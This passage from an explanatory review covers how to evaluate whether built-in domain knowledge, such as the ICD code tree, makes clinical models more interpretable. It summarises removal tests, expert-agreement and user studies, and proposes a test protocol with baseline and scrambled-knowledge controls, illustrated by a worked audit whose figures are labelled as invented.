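| Stability | Retrained models give similar explanations | Errors that every training run repeats |
| Decision performance | People make better decisions with the explanation | Whether the explanation is faithful |

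*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) describes two removal tests for models that read clinical notes and assign ICD codes:

sufficiency = performance on the full text − performance on the cited words alone

comprehensiveness = performance on the full text − performance without the cited words

Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.80 on full notes, 0.76 on the cited words alone and 0.35 without them. Sufficiency is the first drop in accuracy, 0.04, and comprehensiveness is the second, 0.45. Both results are good, because sufficiency should be low and comprehensiveness high. But deleting a cited word may change nothing if the note repeats it elsewhere. Removing words also tests only the inputs, not whether an informed model's units represent what their names suggest.

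Agreement with experts is a measure of an explanation's plausibility. In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) measured this agreement for models that assign ICD codes to hospital discharge summaries. They used an attribution method to find the words each model relied on, then compared them with the words that professional coders had marked as evidence. For the best model, the two sets of words overlapped in roughly 80% of 586 test cases, but exact matches were much less common.

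The comparison is not fully objective. Two of the researchers judged that in about half the cases where the model's words and the coders' words did not overlap, they still had the same meaning. The coders were also inconsistent. One team marked just enough evidence to justify each code, while another marked all the evidence, so the first team's words should have fallen within the second's. This happened for only 55 of the 331 codes that both teams gave to the same documents, although the count may exclude cases where the teams marked exactly the same words.

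A mismatch can also be useful. For some patients with high blood pressure, the models cited a drug as well as the diagnosis. Doctors prescribe the same drug for different conditions, so it is poor evidence for the code, and citing it lowers the agreement score. But if the models rely on drug names, a faithful explanation has to include them.

In the same study, the models missed more codes when they cited fewer words, so a short explanation was a warning sign. This is a reason to be careful when scoring explanations by size, since an empty explanation would get a perfect score.

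Stability is hard to interpret because models can make equally good predictions in different ways. Two of the coding models found almost the same number of correct codes (374 and 379 out of 586), but in about a quarter of cases their explanations differed in how well they matched the coders' words. Each explanation may be faithful to its own model. An auditor only needs to understand the model in use, but a scientist who wants to learn about a disease can't rely on an explanation that changes with every training run.

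### Can people predict the model?

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this ability in undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census records whether people earned more than $50,000.

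In one version of the test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for new cases. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the output for the new cases again. In the other version, they saw a case, the model's prediction and a slightly altered copy. They predicted the output for the copy, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

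Two precautions make this a good design. The students never saw explanations for the cases they had to predict, since an explanation can reveal the model's prediction. LIME, for instance, includes a predicted probability. The researchers also balanced the cases so that students couldn't succeed by working out the true answer and assuming the model had found it too. This balancing is especially important for informed models, because a doctor can often guess what a sensible medical model would predict without understanding the actual model.

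The researchers collected 2,166 predictions and compared five explanation methods. Before seeing explanations, students were right about 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for census records. Only two effects were clear:

- LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points (95% interval: 2 to 20).
- A method that compares each case with a typical example raised accuracy on altered copies by 10 points (1 to 18).

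Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons, so chance alone could have produced one of these results. The intervals were also wide, so some of the other methods may have helped without the study detecting it.

Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the model's reasons for a prediction. These ratings were a poor guide to whether an explanation helped students predict the model's output. When a student rated an explanation 5 instead of 4, the student's chance of a correct prediction changed by between −3 and +5 percentage points. An approach that combined several explanations got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly help.

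*Explainable Benchmarking through the Lense of Concept Learning* (2025) tested whether people could use explanations drawn from a knowledge graph to predict how a question-answering system would behave. In 80% of cases, most of the 41 participants predicted correctly. That figure alone doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because participants might have predicted some of the behaviour without them.

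### Do people make better decisions?

A prediction test forces people to study the explanation, which they may not do when making a decision. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two situations. Participants looked at photos of 24 meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. The researchers made the AI wrong a quarter of the time.

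The explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. In one online experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw both the AI's recommendation and explanations.

| Result | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
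| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people judging the meals | 37% | 63% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Buçinca and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between the explanations in the prediction test. When people judged the meals, they noticed the AI's mistakes more often if the explanations showed similar meals, but they preferred the lists of ingredients and trusted them more. The researchers suspect that the lists took more effort to check, so people followed the AI's recommendation instead.

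Explanations helped overall. People judged 46% of meals correctly without the AI, 68% with its recommendation alone and 74% with explanations. But the AI was right 75% of the time on its own, so people given explanations did no better than the AI.

The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. But guessing the fat in a meal is a low-stakes task, and neither kind of explanation came from a real model. The results are still a concern for informed models because many of their explanations, like the lists of ingredients, name familiar things and rely on readers to apply what they know.

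The way researchers observe people can also affect the result. When 11 people did the judging task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction test had. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention.

Trust is a particularly poor measure of whether an explanation is good. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid the bias than when truthful ones revealed it.

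### Health workers and an ontology-based explanation

*Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) tested Doctor XAI, which uses an ontology to choose the examples for its surrogate model. The analysis covered 28 health workers, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Each estimated two patients' chances of having a heart attack soon and could revise each estimate after seeing an AI's prediction. The prediction came with an explanation for only one of the two patients.

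The researchers measured how far people moved towards the prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |AI's prediction − first estimate|

The AI always predicted a heart attack, which counted as 100%, so someone who moved from 40% to 60% would score 20/60 = 0.33. The median was 0.31 with an explanation and 0 without one, so at least half the participants did not change their estimate when they saw only the prediction. Their stated trust in the system and their confidence in their estimates did not differ significantly between the two versions. Many found the explanation unsatisfactory, and one doctor complained that it slowed the decision.

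The explanation clearly influenced people, but the study can't show that it helped them judge the AI. The researchers used only patients for whom the AI was right, so following its advice was always correct. An explanation that made people accept any advice, right or wrong, would have done just as well. The formula is also flawed, because someone who moved away from the advice, from 40% to 20%, would score 0.33 too.

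The study also does not show whether the ontology mattered, because participants compared an ontology-based explanation with no explanation. An explanation without the ontology might have had the same effect.

### Comparisons with and without the knowledge

Few studies directly compare explanations with and without prior knowledge. *Trepan Reloaded* made this comparison, and people found decision trees easier to understand when they were built with guidance from an ontology.

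*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) comes close to such a comparison. In it, 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about example cases before and after seeing an AI's advice. They saw the result alone, the result with a SHAP plot, or the result with both a SHAP plot and an explanation in clinical terms. They accepted the advice most readily when it included the clinical explanation.

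Users' acceptance of a model is a biased test of whether prior knowledge made it more interpretable. According to *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of studies with hospital staff, acceptance depends partly on whether a system's output agrees with what clinicians already know. Adding clinical knowledge to an explanation could therefore make it more acceptable without making it more faithful to the model or helping clinicians notice bad advice.

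*The Anatomy of Evidence* also makes a partial comparison between two coding models, only one of which was trained on the words coders had marked. That model produced more exact matches with the coders' marks and fewer complete misses. But it was trained to match such marks, so its higher agreement score is weak evidence that it became easier to understand.

*NEURON* (2026) compares clinical systems with and without symbolic knowledge on the same group of patients, and reports finding no earlier controlled comparison of this kind. That claim covers only systems in which a language model uses medical sources to turn SHAP scores into text. Still, researchers have been building knowledge into models for decades, and comparisons like this should be routine by now.

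### A test protocol

A team can combine these measures into a series of tests, starting with the cheaper ones, since they may show that a user study isn't worth running. Before running any of them, the team should write down what it would conclude from each result.

The test should start with a baseline model that lacks the knowledge but predicts equally well. If the informed model were more accurate, people would make better decisions with it even if its explanations were useless. If no baseline is as accurate, the team can limit the comparison to cases where both models make the same prediction. Both models also need the same explanation method and explanations of similar length. If the baseline does as well in removal tests and later in tests with users, the knowledge has not made the model more interpretable. The knowledge may still be worth keeping for another reason, such as enforcing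 a physical law.

The next step is a randomised-knowledge control, preferably repeated with several different scrambles. If the scrambled version does equally well, as it did with gene pathways and irrelevant picture cues, any advantage over the baseline comes from something other than the content of the knowledge, such as having fewer connections. The team can then keep the design but should not present the knowledge as the reasons for the model's predictions.

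The team should then retrain every version, perhaps 20 times, changing only the random starting weights. A difference between two versions means little if it is no larger than the differences between runs of the same version. If the explanations change from run to run, each describes only one trained model and can't support conclusions about a disease or a river. If the explanations are just as stable in the version with scrambled knowledge, their stability isn't evidence that the knowledge is right.

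After that, the team edits a specific piece of knowledge and predicts which outputs should change and which should stay the same. A model that consults a graph whenever it makes a prediction can use the edited graph immediately. If the knowledge only affected training, as a penalty does, the team has to retrain the model. The result can fail in several ways:

- If nothing changes, the model is ignoring the knowledge or working around it, as some question-answering models did with altered graphs and some river models did with the wrong physics.
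- If unrelated outputs change as much as the expected ones, the knowledge has an effect, but the explanations don't show where.
- If an output changes in the wrong direction, the part of the model named after that knowledge may represent something else.

The last test is a task for the people who will use the explanations. Different groups should see explanations from the baseline, informed and scrambled models without knowing which is which. They should first predict the model's output in new cases, with the model wrong in about half of them. They should then make realistic decisions with the model's advice, which should be wrong in some cases. The team can also ask which explanations people prefer, but should report the answers separately.

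If the informed model passes every earlier test but doesn't help users, its explanations may be faithful but too hard to use, so the team should present them differently. If users do better even though the edits had no effect, the explanations are useful but don't show that the model relies on the knowledge. If users make better decisions only when the model is right, the explanations are probably just leading them to follow it.

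User tests need many responses. Hase and Bansal collected about 200 for each method and task, which gave a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. Halving that margin would take about four times as many responses.

### A worked audit

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the ICD tree makes its readmission model easier to understand. The figures in this example are invented.

The team trains three neural networks. In the informed network, each unit in the first layer receives only the codes under one heading in the ICD tree, such as diseases of the circulatory system. The scrambled network keeps the same headings and group sizes but assigns codes to the headings at random. The baseline network has no groups. Every explanation lists the six codes that raised a patient's predicted risk the most, and explanations from the informed and scrambled networks also arrange these codes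 under that network's headings.

The team trains each version 20 times, then recruits 60 discharge nurses and assigns 20 to each version. Each nurse sees explanations for 32 patients and predicts how the model's output will change when the team alters those patients' records.

| Invented result | No tree | Real tree | Scrambled tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Fall in predicted risk when the six codes are deleted (percentage points) | 12 | 20 | 20 |
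| Correlation between importance scores from different training runs | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Nurses' correct predictions | 63% | 71% | 71% |

Afterwards, every nurse compares explanations from the real and scrambled trees side by side, and 48 of the 60 prefer those from the real tree, presumably because its groupings make sense. The real tree puts low potassium under "Disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance", while the scrambled tree might put a broken wrist there.

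The team also edits the real tree by moving heart failure from the circulatory diseases to the digestive diseases, and retrains the network. It expects the predictions to change for patients who have heart failure and another circulatory disease, because the two codes no longer feed into the same unit. These patients' predicted risks change by 1.1 percentage points on average, but they also change by 1.0 points when the team retrains the network without editing the tree, so the edit has almost no effect.

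Both tree versions did better than the baseline, so grouping the codes seems to help, perhaps because a network with fewer connections relies on fewer codes. But random groups helped just as much as medical ones, so these results don't show that the medical knowledge made the model more interpretable. The nurses preferred the real tree's explanations, which shows that they are more plausible. If the team had asked only about that preference, it would have concluded that the medical knowledge did make the model more interpretable.

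The test doesn't prove that the medical content is useless. If the 95% interval for the difference between the nurses' scores with the real and scrambled trees runs from −6 to +6 points, the real tree could still have a small advantage that 60 nurses were too few to detect.

The task may also have hidden a benefit of the real tree, because the nurses saw the individual codes and could make their predictions without using the headings. In a follow-up, the team could show only the headings. A nurse can guess which conditions a heading covers in the real tree but not in the scrambled one. If the nurses then did better with the real tree, its practical advantage would be that they could understand the model from a shorter explanation.

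Until then, the hospital can tell staff which codes affected a prediction, but it shouldn't claim that the model reasons in medical categories. The tree doesn't reduce accuracy and the nurses like the headings, so there is a case for keeping them. But the team should first check whether familiar headings make nurses more likely to accept a wrong prediction, as the ingredient lists seem to have done in the food experiment.
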